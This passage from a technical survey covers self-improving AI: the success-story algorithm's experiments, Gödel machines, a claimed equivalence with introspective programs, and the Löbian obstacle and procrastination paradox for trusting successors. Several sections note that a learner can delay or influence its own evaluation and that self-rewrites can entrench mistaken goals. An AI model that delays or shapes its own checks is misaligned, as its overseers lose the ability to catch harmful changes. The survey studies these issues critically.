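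Part of the blame also depends on when the system evaluates itself. Suppose reward after time 300 came in steadily at 0.06 per step and the system had evaluated itself at time 320, with a total of 61.2. The changes made after 300 would have failed, with an average reward of 0.06 per step against 0.26, but those made after 200 would have passed, with 0.26 against 0.233. The changes made after 200 fail only if the evaluation comes after about time 371. The system then discards them because it waited too long to evaluate itself after something later went wrong. That is fair only if they caused the delay, which is possible because the policy can influence when evaluations happen.

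An enabling change that lowers reward at first, like B in the earlier example, also depends on timing, because it survives only if no evaluation comes while reward is lower. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that their method looks greedy, but reply that the learner can adjust how greedy it is by learning when to call for an evaluation. The system may also make a discarded change again, because in both of their implementations no instruction's probability can fall to zero.

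### What the experiments showed

The most informative experiment used a maze of 23 by 23 squares with seven goals at increasing distances from the start. The agent could see only whether the way ahead, to the left or to the right was free, not where it was in the maze. It had to find goals 1 to 4, in order, ten times. Then the experimenters added goal 5 for the next ten rounds, then goal 6, then goal 7.

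The agent used *Levin search*, which tries programs and gives each one running time in proportion to its probability. If no program succeeds, it doubles the total time and tries again, so it tends to find short, fast programs first. In the adaptive version, each success makes the instructions of the successful program more probable in later searches. These adjustments are the changes to the policy. They are not guaranteed to help with the next goal, so Schmidhuber and colleagues compared adaptive search with and without the success-story algorithm.

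| Steps for the whole sequence, in thousands | Adaptive search alone | With the success-story algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Policy carried over when a goal is added | 1,820 | 873 |
| Policy reset when a goal is added | 1,670 | 1,050 |

Levin search without any learning needed about 39.4 million steps for just one round with each of the four sets of goals, compared with 671,000 for the combined system with a carried-over policy. When the policy was carried over, adaptive search alone finished the whole sequence with 996 modifications in force. With the success-story algorithm added, it finished with 63, about 6% as many.

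The comparison is fair in that Schmidhuber and colleagues tried 95 learning rates for each method and used the best. Adaptive search with a carried-over policy did best at a rate of 0.05 on its own and 0.2 with the success-story algorithm. Being able to undo mistakes evidently made faster learning worthwhile. At large learning rates, adaptive search alone failed to find many of the goals, whereas the combined system solved every task at every rate. But Schmidhuber and colleagues give only a single total for each method, with no measure of variation between runs.

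Undoing earlier changes helped the agent move from goal 5 to goal 6. The shortest program that reaches goal 5 has four instructions, the last of which is "go forward until blocked, then turn right". The best program for goal 6 is the same except that it ends with a jump back to an earlier instruction. After learning the way to goal 5, the agent had become so biased towards that program that it rarely tried a jump there. When time passed without enough new reward, the algorithm undid recent adjustments until the criterion held again, which made jumps more likely. The agent's first round with goal 6 took 85 thousand steps, compared with 192 thousand for adaptive search alone.

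The algorithm did not always undo harmful changes soon enough. In the first round with goal 5, the combined system took 345,000 steps when it carried over its policy but only 237,000 after a reset. Schmidhuber and colleagues attribute this to overtraining on the first four goals. The algorithm can remove a harmful bias only after the bias has lowered reward enough to show up in the averages, while a reset removes it at once.

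The learning rule stayed fixed in the maze experiment, but a second experiment made it part of the policy, as in the 1994 program that edits its own instruction probabilities. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph (1997), in *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies*, call this kind of learner a self-modifying policy. The learner had to compute five functions of increasing difficulty: x + y, x + y − z, and the second, fourth and eighth powers of x + y − z. It received a reward of 1 for each answer within 0.0001 of the correct value, and the experimenters gradually moved to harder functions as its reward accelerated.

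After about 100 million trials, the learner computed the hardest function almost perfectly. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials. The learner made about 500,000 modifications to its own probabilities, and about 200 were still valid at the end. It greatly increased how often it modified itself early in its life, then cut back near the end, when there was little left to learn.

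That pattern is what one would hope to see from a system that learns how to learn. Random search is a weak baseline, though, and the sequence of tasks helped a lot, because each power in the series requires just one more multiplication than the last. The experiment also didn't test a learner that modified itself without the success-story algorithm, so the result does not show how much the undoing contributed. Schmidhuber's earlier experiments have the same gap. On a grid of 9 by 6 squares, the average trip to the goal took 12,637 time steps with self-modification switched off, and about 80 at the end of a run with both self-modification and undoing switched on.

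The most complex task involved two agents in a space of 600 by 500 pixels. Agent A had to find a key and open a door for agent B, who then had to find a second key and open another door, so that one of them could reach the goal. The agent that reached it received 5 points and the other received 3. At first they reached the goal once every 300,000 cycles. Over 130,000 trials, the average trial became 60 times shorter, averaged over 4 simulations. Several variants of Q-learning failed on this task. Since both agents earned reward whenever either reached the goal, each agent's changes also got credit for the other's progress.

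*Using the Success-Story Algorithm for Training Animats with Self-Modifying Policies* (Zhao and Schmidhuber, 1998) extended the work to artificial animals. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (Bossens, Townsend and Sobey, 2019) combined the success-story algorithm with a deep recurrent Q-network, a neural network that has a memory and learns the values of actions. The self-modifying policy could decide when to train the network and when to act on its output, while the algorithm evaluated the policy's changes. The agents ran in small mazes for up to 80 million steps, with no signal to mark the end of an attempt.

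On its own, the network learned a nearly optimal path early in 4 of the 10 difficult mazes, but it often got stuck in the others. The combined system did equally well on those 4 and rarely got stuck in the rest. In corridors where the network's advice was bad, the policy ignored it and relied on a general sense of direction. Bossens and colleagues drew these conclusions by inspecting maps of the agents' movements. They too did not test a self-modifying learner without the success-story algorithm, so the 1997 maze sequence remains the best evidence that the undoing itself helps.

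### What the criterion guarantees

The criterion describes only the past. In the example with tags at 100, 200 and 300, it holds in full after the evaluation at time 400, even though the preceding hundred steps were the system's worst. A system that never changes anything also satisfies it. Schmidhuber and colleagues say that neither their method nor any other can guarantee ever-rising reward in general environments, or guarantee finding the best policy. To draw conclusions about the future, they explicitly assume that changes that have survived every evaluation so far will remain useful until the next one.

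The evidence for that assumption is thin, because each block of changes has only one history. In 1994 Schmidhuber replied that a learner with one life has no other evidence to use. He did not think it catastrophic if a harmful change survived by luck, since later changes will usually have made up for it and the system can still cancel it out. This is a reasonable defence of the system's total reward, but it does not show that a particular change's survival is evidence that it helped.

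To estimate how many flukes to expect, suppose that no change has any effect, that the reward between evaluations is independent random noise with no exact ties, and that the evaluations come at equal intervals. By Erik Sparre Andersen's theorem about random walks, the lower convex hull after *n* evaluations then has an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n corners, counting the present moment as one. For 1,000 evaluations this is about 7.5. The algorithm would therefore discard more than 99% of the useless blocks, but about six or seven would remain, and their averages would form a success story.

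Flukes that survive for a while become hard to remove, because the average since an old tag covers so much time that a recent run of poor reward barely changes it. In his 1994 experiments, Schmidhuber found that the algorithm hardly ever undid anything older than the ten most recent successful runs of edits. He took this as a sign of stability, but it protects old mistakes as much as old knowledge.

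The algorithm also does not distinguish better learning from an environment that gives higher rewards. Suppose the changes made after time 300 had done nothing, but all rewards had doubled at that moment. The system would have received 0.6 per step, and the useless changes would have passed easily. Bossens calls this overly eager learning. The reverse is worse, because a system can lose what it has learned when it moves to a task with lower rewards. In one of his illustrations, the best possible reward falls from 7 per step on one task to −6 on the next. Even a system that performs the new task perfectly will undo everything it has learned about both tasks.

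Schmidhuber had considered changes of task in 1994 and thought the question misleading, because from the learner's point of view the only task is to collect as much reward as possible. The learner cannot know whether a drop in reward comes from outside or from something it did long ago. He expected the algorithm to undo changes in reverse order until the policy suited both tasks, and to discard them all only if the strategies learned for the old task were useless for the new one. Bossens's illustration is a counterexample to that last claim, since the fall in reward is unrelated to how useful the strategies are. The 1997 paper is more cautious and says that the method makes little sense where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does.

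As a remedy, Bossens tested a version that keeps a separate clock and reward total for each task and compares the system's reward on a task with a running average for that task. This requires the system to know which task it is working on. The test used 18 tasks that came up repeatedly over 90 million steps, with 18 runs for each method. The self-modifying policy could adjust how much a deep recurrent Q-network explored and how fast it learned.

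With the original algorithm, the number of stored changes rose when the agent moved to a task with higher rewards and fell when it moved to one with lower rewards (correlation 0.63). This positive correlation disappeared in the two versions of the remedy that Bossens tried. Those versions ended with averages of 1,405 and 1,810 stored changes, compared with 20 for the original.

The corrections had little or no effect on reward. The original algorithm earned 0.015 per step, the two corrected versions 0.019 and 0.017, and the network without any self-modification 0.016, with no statistically significant differences among them. Using a separate network for each task earned 0.309. Bossens had correctly identified a fault in how the algorithm assigns credit, but keeping 70 to 90 times as many changes made little difference when those changes controlled only two settings of a network that was forgetting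 its tasks anyway.

The last weakness is that the learner can delay its own evaluation, although it cannot edit the test, which lies outside the policy. In the self-modifying systems, no evaluation takes place until the policy ends a run of edits by executing a particular instruction. In the 1997 version, this instruction also sets how many more non-zero rewards must arrive before the evaluation.

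Schmidhuber had good reasons for this. Rewards may arrive long after the change that earned them, and some changes help only in combination, so a fixed schedule might undo good changes too early. He also pointed out that waiting counts against the system, because the averages include the waiting time, and that the expected delay is finite as long as the instruction's probability stays above zero. That delay can still be long, and the lost time has no effect until an evaluation happens. The 1997 rule adds a risk because it counts rewards instead of time. A change that stops the rewards also delays the evaluation that would undo it, until some chance action earns a reward again.

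Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, makes the stronger claim that the method automatically learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. The test compares average rewards without accounting for their reliability, so a learner would acquire this habit only if it happened to raise reward. The function-learning experiment is weak evidence either way, because the experimenters fixed the wait at five rewards and let the learner decide only when to end each run of edits.

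## The Gödel machine, which accepts only proven changes

The success-story algorithm measures reward after making changes and undoes those that did not improve it. A *Gödel machine* makes a change only after proving that the change will raise its expected reward over its remaining lifetime. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a theoretical design, and nobody has yet built a complete one. Here, a change is "sound" if the machine has proved from stated axioms that the change is useful. Whether the change also raises long-run value depends on whether the proven statement is true.

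### The program and its axioms

The machine is a computer that runs once, for *T* steps, where *T* may be unknown. Its memory at time *t* is a string of bits, s(t), which includes a clock, the latest input, the latest output and the program *p*. At the start, *p* has two parts that run in parallel. The *problem solver* interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The *proof searcher* looks for useful rewrites of *p*. Since the searcher is part of *p*, it can also find rewrites of itself.

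The usual measure of success is the expected reward from now until the end of life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here Env is the state of the environment, r(τ) is the reward at step τ, and μ is the probability distribution that governs how the environment reacts. The designers may not know μ, but they specify a set *M* of distributions that contains it. They could also choose another measure, such as worst-case reward or reward per unit of time.

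The searcher reasons from axioms stored in *p*.

| Subject of the axioms | Example of what they state |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless there is a jump |
| Rewards and costs | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits read 11 |
| Environment | The environment follows one of the distributions in *M* |
| Uncertainty and text | The laws of arithmetic, probability and string manipulation |
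| Initial state | The contents of memory at time 1, including *p* |
| Utility | The formula for *u* |

The machine counts all computation, including the search for proofs. The initial-state axioms require *p* to contain a full description of *p*. This is possible because a program can print its own text without storing a complete second copy. It stores a template and fills the gap in the template with the template itself.

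### From search to switch

The searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs using six special instructions. Two extend the current proof, either by adding an axiom or by applying a rule of inference to earlier theorems. One deletes a theorem to free memory. Another turns an observation into a theorem, such as "bits 6 to 9 read 1001 at time 7,775,555", because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. Of the remaining two, one writes a candidate rewrite, called the *switchprog*, and the other checks whether the latest theorem justifies running it. The instructions can add only lines that follow from the axioms and observations, so every proof is valid.

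The searcher uses Levin search to try techniques, as the agent in the maze did with its programs. If some technique *w*, with probability P(w), can write the needed proof in *f* steps, the search takes at most a fixed multiple of f/P(w) steps. This is optimal in the sense that the factor 1/P(w) does not grow with the difficulty of the problem, but that factor can be enormous. If there are 16 equally likely instructions and the right technique is 20 instructions long, its probability is about 10⁻²⁴. If the technique needs 1,000 steps, the search may take more than 10²⁷ steps, or about 38 billion years at a billion steps per second.

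Marcus Hutter's earlier proof-based systems could never remove slowdowns of this kind because their searchers were fixed. Schmidhuber puts these slowdowns at far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in typical cases. A Gödel machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but it still has to find the first proof with its original searcher.

A theorem that justifies a rewrite specifies a time t₁ for the switch. If t₁ has not yet passed, the machine sets a bit called *switchbit* from 0 to 1, waits until t₁, and transfers control to the switchprog. The switchprog can rewrite everything in memory, including the problem solver, the searcher and the axioms, except what the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the input.

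### What the machine has to prove

The *target theorem* compares two futures that differ in one bit:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

In words, running the switchprog at t₁ gives higher expected utility than leaving *p* as it is. An unchanged *p* keeps searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of every rewrite the searcher would later find and adopt, and accounts for the time spent finding them.

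The coding agent from the earlier example starts with 40 points and may make three changes. It ends with 50 points if it makes A first and 55 if it makes B first. Suppose its searcher finds A first. If it would soon find B and prove that B is worth making, then waiting is worth 55 points, ignoring the resources the search uses. The target theorem for A is then false, so a machine that proves only true statements will not adopt A. If the searcher would find nothing else before the agent's life ends, waiting is worth 40 points. The target theorem for A is then true, since A gains 6 points even if no other change follows.

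The left-hand side is the expected reward of the actual successor for the rest of its life, so it includes the effects of any later changes the successor makes to itself. Schmidhuber often heard the objection that the target theorem concerns only the first change, which might wreck the searcher and lead to destructive changes afterwards. He replied that the machine makes the first change only if it has proved that the change is useful given all its consequences, including the later changes it leads to.

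This is why the machine needs no separate level for judging changes to how it learns, or another level above that. A rewrite of the problem solver, the searcher or even the target theorem must pass the same test, which measures expected reward over the rest of the machine's life. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all possible meta-levels into one.

The collapse makes some proofs much harder. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the brief interruption. But a faster searcher helps only if its later rewrites are good. To prove that they will be, the machine may have to show that whatever its successor proves is true, and Löb's theorem limits how far it can do so.

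Proofs about the near future can be simpler. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The agent cannot work out the best route in time, but it can prove that it will go hungry unless it leaves now. So it changes its evening plans slightly and postpones the other decisions. In another example, the best behaviour is to press a lever for ever, but the initial solver begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof shows that the machine should skip that phase and start pressing.

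### Does a proof make the change better?

Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* assumes that *u* is formalizable and that the axioms are consistent. It concludes that whenever the machine changes itself after proving a target theorem, running the switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The target theorem already states this, so the argument only has to justify the step from "provable" to "true". Schmidhuber argues that if the switchprog were not the best option, a consistent system could not prove that it was.

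Consistency is too weak for this step in general. The two properties are:

- **Consistency:** the axioms never prove both a statement and its negation.
- **Soundness for target theorems:** whenever the axioms prove a target theorem, that theorem is true.

Suppose an axiom states that every press of the lever earns a reward, but in fact the rewards stop after 1,000 presses. The axioms can still be consistent with one another. The machine proves that it should press the lever for ever. It may also delete its searcher to press faster, as Schmidhuber expects in environments that reward such simple behaviour. If it does, it will have no way to search for a remedy when the rewards stop. The change is harmful even though every step met the theorem's stated premises.

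Axioms can be false about arithmetic as well as about the world, even when they are consistent. For example, if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, then adding the statement that they are inconsistent produces a larger set that is also consistent but proves something false.

Consistency is enough in the special case where *T* is known and the axioms correctly describe the hardware, the environment and the rewards in enough detail to calculate both sides of the target theorem. The system can then disprove any false target theorem by carrying out the calculation, so if it is consistent, it cannot also prove that theorem. But if the designers know only that the environment belongs to some large set, they cannot rely on such a calculation and need soundness as a separate premise.

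A false axiom can also make the system inconsistent later, because the machine adds its observations as theorems. If the lever machine still has its searcher at the 1,001st press, it observes that no reward arrives, which contradicts its axiom. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement, including every target theorem, so the machine could then "prove" that any rewrite is an improvement.

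Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions. If the axioms give a reward a probability of 0.99, its absence does not refute them. He also thinks it may be most realistic to treat the hardware as probabilistic, because all physical hardware makes errors. Then no theorem about the machine is certain, and a rewrite is an improvement only with some probability. He does not work out how likely a long series of such rewrites is to include a harmful one.

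The designers also have to decide how much to assume about the environment. If *M* contains many distributions, it is more likely to contain the right one, but a proof must then either hold for all of them or rely on further axioms that weight them. A narrow *M* makes proofs easier but mistakes more likely. One of Schmidhuber's suggestions is the Speed Prior, which gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute. This is a substantive assumption about the world, so even with proofs, the designers still have to choose a bias when they choose the axioms.

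The requirement that utility be formalizable is easier to meet, but a precisely stated goal can still be the wrong one. The machine may rewrite *u* only if it can prove that doing so is better according to the present *u*, so it will not install a function that gives it huge rewards for nothing. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent realistic. The same rule protects a mistaken goal as much as a good one.

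### What "globally optimal" leaves out

The theorem applies only to changes that the machine makes. If the machine never proves a target theorem, it keeps its initial solver forever, and the theorem about its changes is vacuously true. Schmidhuber acknowledges that one can construct environments and utility functions for which no proof exists, and that a machine with limited resources also misses improvements whose proofs are too long for its time or memory. A machine that spends half its time searching for proofs and never finds one takes twice as long on each task as its initial solver would take alone.

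Schmidhuber plays down the undecidability results behind some of these cases because they concern infinitely many inputs, whereas a machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. This is a fair reply to the claim that only trivial improvements are provable, but it doesn't help with a finite calculation that takes longer than the machine has left.

He also argues that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". Yet people often adopt changes without proof because tests went well, and his own success-story algorithm also relies on results. A Gödel machine can use test results too, since it proves statements about *expected* reward. With suitable probability axioms, it might prove that an experiment is worth running, or that a change is worth making given the outcome. Unlike an engineer, though, it can act on a good test result only if its axioms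 specify how much weight the evidence has and its searcher finds the proof in time.

The word "globally" is also easy to misread, because the machine compares a rewrite only with what its own searcher would otherwise achieve, and that searcher may be poor. In the coding example, C gains 9 points at once but blocks all further changes. The machine must reject C if its searcher would soon find B, because waiting is then worth 55 points and C only 49. If the searcher would never find anything else, waiting is worth 40, so the machine may accept C as "globally optimal" even though it can then never improve again.

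Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >. The machine then accepts any change it can prove will not make things worse. This allows more changes, but the corresponding optimality theorem no longer guarantees any gain.

### How far implementation has come

In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, about an implementation he was working on. Steunebrink had written Sleight, a system in which running programs can inspect and modify their own code, variables and pending operations. It divides its work into tiny blocks and can interrupt itself between any two, which gives it about 50 million opportunities per second on a desktop computer.

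In Steunebrink's view, the technical problem of letting a program inspect itself at any time was solved, but the part that would justify a change was unfinished. He was still working out how to describe Sleight's rules of operation inside a program that Sleight runs, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would cope, because they usually assume that the data they reason about stays the same while they work, and this prover would have to reason about a running program that contains it. He was not optimistic that one could start a Gödel machine and wait for results. He expected that people would have to test and correct self-improving systems as they grew, much as schools do with children.

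Theorem provers have improved much since then, but they do not supply true axioms about an open-ended environment. Recent systems named after the Gödel machine do not require proofs. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision of a Gödel Machine* calls the Huxley-Gödel Machine a partial implementation and explains that formal proofs of long-term benefit are almost impossible in practice. These systems rewrite their own code, but the optimality theorem does not apply to them because it depends on the proofs.

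### The claimed equivalence with introspective programs

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a different condition, which they call the *introspection threshold*. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can simulate its own operation. They base this on John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones.

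Their basic program reads its own source code *e*, simulates it for at most *T* steps (here a limit on the simulation, not a lifetime), evaluates the result with a procedure *V*, and uses a procedure *M* to write a successor:

e′ = M(V(simulation of e for T steps))

Kleene's second recursion theorem, from the 1930s, implies that such programs exist, since it lets a program use its own source code. Zhang and colleagues claim that their framework is equivalent to the Gödel machine and that the optimality guarantee carries over.

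The equivalence holds only after Zhang and colleagues replace two parts of the program. The new *V* accepts a rewrite only if the simulation contains a valid proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem, and the new *M* is Schmidhuber's proof searcher. They also add his axioms and utility function, then prove that the resulting program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine, in the same order. This is a reasonable way to express a Gödel machine in another notation, but the guarantee carries over because the proof requirement does. An introspective program that judges its changes by a benchmark, or by its own evaluation of them, gets no guarantee from this result. The argument also has the same gap as the original, since it relies on consistency to infer from a proof that the comparison of utilities is true.

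Elsewhere in the paper, they write that an introspective self-improver inevitably gives up global optimality and approaches it only as *T* grows without limit. That fits a program whose evaluator uses only a bounded simulation, but it conflicts with their theorem about the modified version, which is supposed to be globally optimal for any *T*.

Their completeness theorem has a more basic flaw. It states that any program of this kind can reach every possible source code through a finite series of its own modifications. By their definition, however, a program's own *V* and *M* determine its successor, so each starting program has only one possible series. The proof replaces *M* with one that works through all possible contents in turn, and *V* with one that accepts everything. But a program whose *M* always returns the source code unchanged also meets the definition, and it never changes. The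 argument shows at most that some choice of *V* and *M* leads to any given code, whether better or worse.

The threshold remains a conjecture. Zhang and colleagues say that crossing it would not guarantee better performance, and that available evidence does not show that current language models have crossed it. A model able to read and simulate all its own weights could propose better-informed changes, but it would still need a reason to accept them.

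## Whether a system can trust its modified successors

If a Gödel machine installs a better proof searcher, the new searcher will find rewrites that the old one would have missed. The old searcher cannot list those rewrites and check them in advance, so it has to show they will be good without identifying them.

The Alignment Forum article *Vingean reflection* defines the term as reasoning about a system, often a version of oneself, whose exact outputs one cannot predict. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to expect moves that led towards a win. An agent that reasons this way about a successor may use general claims, such as "every action the successor takes will be safe", but cannot rely on knowing any particular action. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*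 (2015), asked how such reasoning could be reliable even when the later versions are far more intelligent than the agent reasoning about them.

Here, a change is "sound" if the system can establish, by proof or by probability, that its successor will do at least as well as the system would have without the change. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the version with proofs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An agent "tiles" if its important properties repeat in each new version. They found that a system that acts only on proofs cannot in general approve a successor that uses the same proof system. The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

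### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

Let T be a consistent proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic. (T was a lifetime in the discussion of Gödel machines.) Proofs are strings of symbols, and numbers can encode strings, so T can express statements about its own proofs. Write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The statement □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Anyone who relies on T believes this for every φ, yet T can prove it only for statements that it can prove anyway. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency:

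1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.
2. Add the axiom "not φ" to T and call the result T\*. Then T\* proves that T does not prove φ.
3. If T\* were inconsistent, T could prove φ by contradiction. So if T does not prove φ, T\* is consistent. T\* can carry out this argument too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T\* is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows how this affects a simple agent. The agent has a default action and a component called the suggester, which nobody fully trusts. The suggester may propose another action, together with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise. People who believe T proves only truths can see that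 this agent never does worse than its default.

Now the suggester proposes installing a successor of the same design, which also uses T. Suppose the agent can already prove that the successor's default is at least as good as its own. It still has to justify the successor's departures from that default, in two steps:

- If the successor takes some other action *b*, then T proves that *b* is at least as good as the default.
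- If T proves that *b* is at least as good as the default, then it is.

The first step follows from the successor's code. The second is □φ → φ, and the agent needs this for every possible *b* because it does not know which action the successor will take. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default. If T proves only truths, it therefore cannot prove the second step for every *b* unless the default really is the worst choice available.

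The problem arises even if the successor differs from the agent only in some minor detail. The agent's builders justified its design by relying on the truth of T's theorems, and the agent cannot repeat their argument from inside T. It can avoid the problem if it can work out and check each of the successor's actions, or prove that the successor will act exactly as it would itself. But in either case, the agent could have foreseen all of the successor's decisions.

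Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the obstacle too, along with a second problem. A Gödel machine that waits instead of rewriting itself keeps the same axioms, which it cannot prove consistent. If the axioms are inconsistent, the machine could approve any rewrite, and the first one it accepted might happen to be the best possible. Since the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove, as the target theorem requires, that any rewrite is strictly better than waiting. Relaxing the theorem's > to ≥ doesn't help much, because the machine would then have to prove that the rewrite is as good as the best possible one.

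### Successors with weaker proof systems

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can carry out the second step for a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ has these axioms about T₆. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because neither system has such axioms about itself.

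The T₆ agent can approve a T₅ successor, and six rewrites take the system from T₆ to T₀. At T₀ it can still act on proofs, but it cannot approve another successor by this argument. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand rewrites, but the number is always finite, and the system can prove less after each rewrite.

The opposite approach is to add the missing axioms, constructing a system T that extends ZFC and includes axioms stating that T's own theorems are true. By Gödel's theorem, T is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate how badly an agent this confident in its successors may behave, using an example that does not depend on the details of formal logic.

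### A button that nobody presses

An agent's only goal is for somebody to press a certain button, and it does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will face the same choice at the next step, running the same code.

In the *procrastination paradox*, the agent considers doing nothing now. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have a valid argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so it can do nothing now. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

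An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot carry out the argument because it cannot show that its successor's proofs are true, so it falls back on its default and presses the button. The limitation that blocks good rewrites therefore also prevents this mistake, and Fallenstein and Soares warn that a method for allowing good rewrites must not bring the mistake back.

An endless series of different proof systems does not solve the problem. In Marcello's waterfall, a design named after Herreshoff, each system proves that the next one is sound, meaning that its theorems are true. No system proves this about itself, so Löb's theorem does not apply directly. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every system in such a series extends ordinary arithmetic, then all of them have only "nonstandard" models. A nonstandard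 model satisfies the axioms but contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The systems may be consistent, but some of their theorems are false for the ordinary numbers. In the example, they can imply that the button gets pressed at some step, although it does not get pressed at step 1, step 2 or any other step that will ever arrive.

### What makes the chain go wrong

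Let Pₙ be the claim that the button gets pressed at step *n* or later. An agent that waits at step *n* relies on Pₙ₊₁ implying Pₙ, which holds because a press at a later step also counts as a press at step *n* or later. But the implications P₂ → P₁, P₃ → P₂ and so on all hold even if every Pₙ is false. Each one shows that a claim is true only if the next claim is true, and there is no last step whose claim could be established independently.

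The same thing can happen with enabling changes such as B, the reorganization of the coding agent's code. If the number of changes is unlimited, each successor could reorganize the code again on the grounds that the next one will benefit even more. The score would fall from 40 to 39 to 38, and no system would ever achieve the expected gain. With a limited budget, the definition of long-run value ends the chain at W(*s*, 0) = U(*s*), the utility of the final system. With no limit, each system's value depends on the next one's, and the definition alone does not determine any of them.

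A finite horizon fixes this problem. If the button stops working after step 100, the agent at step 100 has no successor to leave the job to, so it must press the button itself. Earlier agents can then rightly wait. But the last step must be fixed. If every agent plans 100 steps ahead of its own step, it can always leave the press to the end of its plan, and that end moves one step later each time.

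Discounting also helps. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the value of pressing the button by 0.9, and let vₙ be the value of the situation at step *n*, as measured at that step. Pressing at once is worth 1, and no situation is worth more than that. If all the agents wait, then

v₁ = 0.9 v₂ = 0.81 v₃ = … = 0.9ᵏ v₁₊ₖ

so v₁ is at most 0.9ᵏ for every *k*. The only possible value is 0, which is correct for a button that nobody presses, and pressing it is clearly better. Without discounting, the equations become v₁ = v₂ = v₃ and so on, which hold equally well if every value is 1. A promise to press the button later can then be passed on for ever without losing any of its apparent value.

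Discounting gives almost no weight to events in the distant future, which may be the wrong goal. In the online discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one contributor asks whether a wonderful civilization that eventually dies out could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that exists indefinitely. If not, no discount rate describes what is at stake. The discussion also suggests why Fallenstein and Soares care about such an artificial case. People can see that the agent should press the button at once, so a formal system that does not reach this conclusion has not captured how people reason about infinite situations.

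### Keeping proofs but limiting trust

Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising infinite series of proof systems, which Fallenstein found in 2013. Every system in the series proves only truths, and each proves that the next is right about a limited class of statements, those of the form "for every step *t*, X holds", where a computer can check X at any single step. "The AI never destroys the world" can have this form, but "somebody eventually presses the button" does not, because no finite number of steps without a press refutes it. An agent can therefore make any number of rewrites relying on its successors' proofs that something bad will never happen, but it cannot rely on their proofs that something good eventually will.

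Discounting brings more goals into the permitted class. To prove that an action is at least as good as the default, it is enough to prove the following for all cutoffs *m* and *m′*:

(action's discounted reward up to *m*) + (most that could follow after *m*) ≥ (default's discounted reward up to *m′*)

A computer can check this inequality for any given pair of cutoffs if the utilities and discount factors are rational numbers it can calculate. The part of the future it has not calculated contributes at most the second term, which shrinks towards zero as *m* grows.

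*Parametric polymorphism*, from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, hides the countdown from T₇ to T₀. The agent's axioms contain a symbol κ for an unspecified number. Roughly, when the agent reasons about κ, it may rely on its successor's theorems with κ − 1 in place of κ. Since κ has no stated value, all the versions can use the same axioms. But whatever number κ stands for, only finitely many agents can hand over to a successor.

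*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, Abram Demski's summary of a MIRI workshop, describes parametric polymorphism and the consistency waterfall as solving both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. The consistency waterfall is a modified waterfall in which each system asserts only that the next is consistent.

| Design | Can it go on rewriting itself? | Does it press the button? | Main cost |
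|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ZFC throughout | No | At once | Cannot approve a successor like itself |
| Weaker system each time, from T₇ | Seven times | After at most seven delays | Loses proving power |
| Marcello's waterfall | Yes | Never | Wrong about ordinary numbers |
| Consistency waterfall | Yes | Yes | Has to change at every step |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes | Yes | Can rely on copies only about later decisions |

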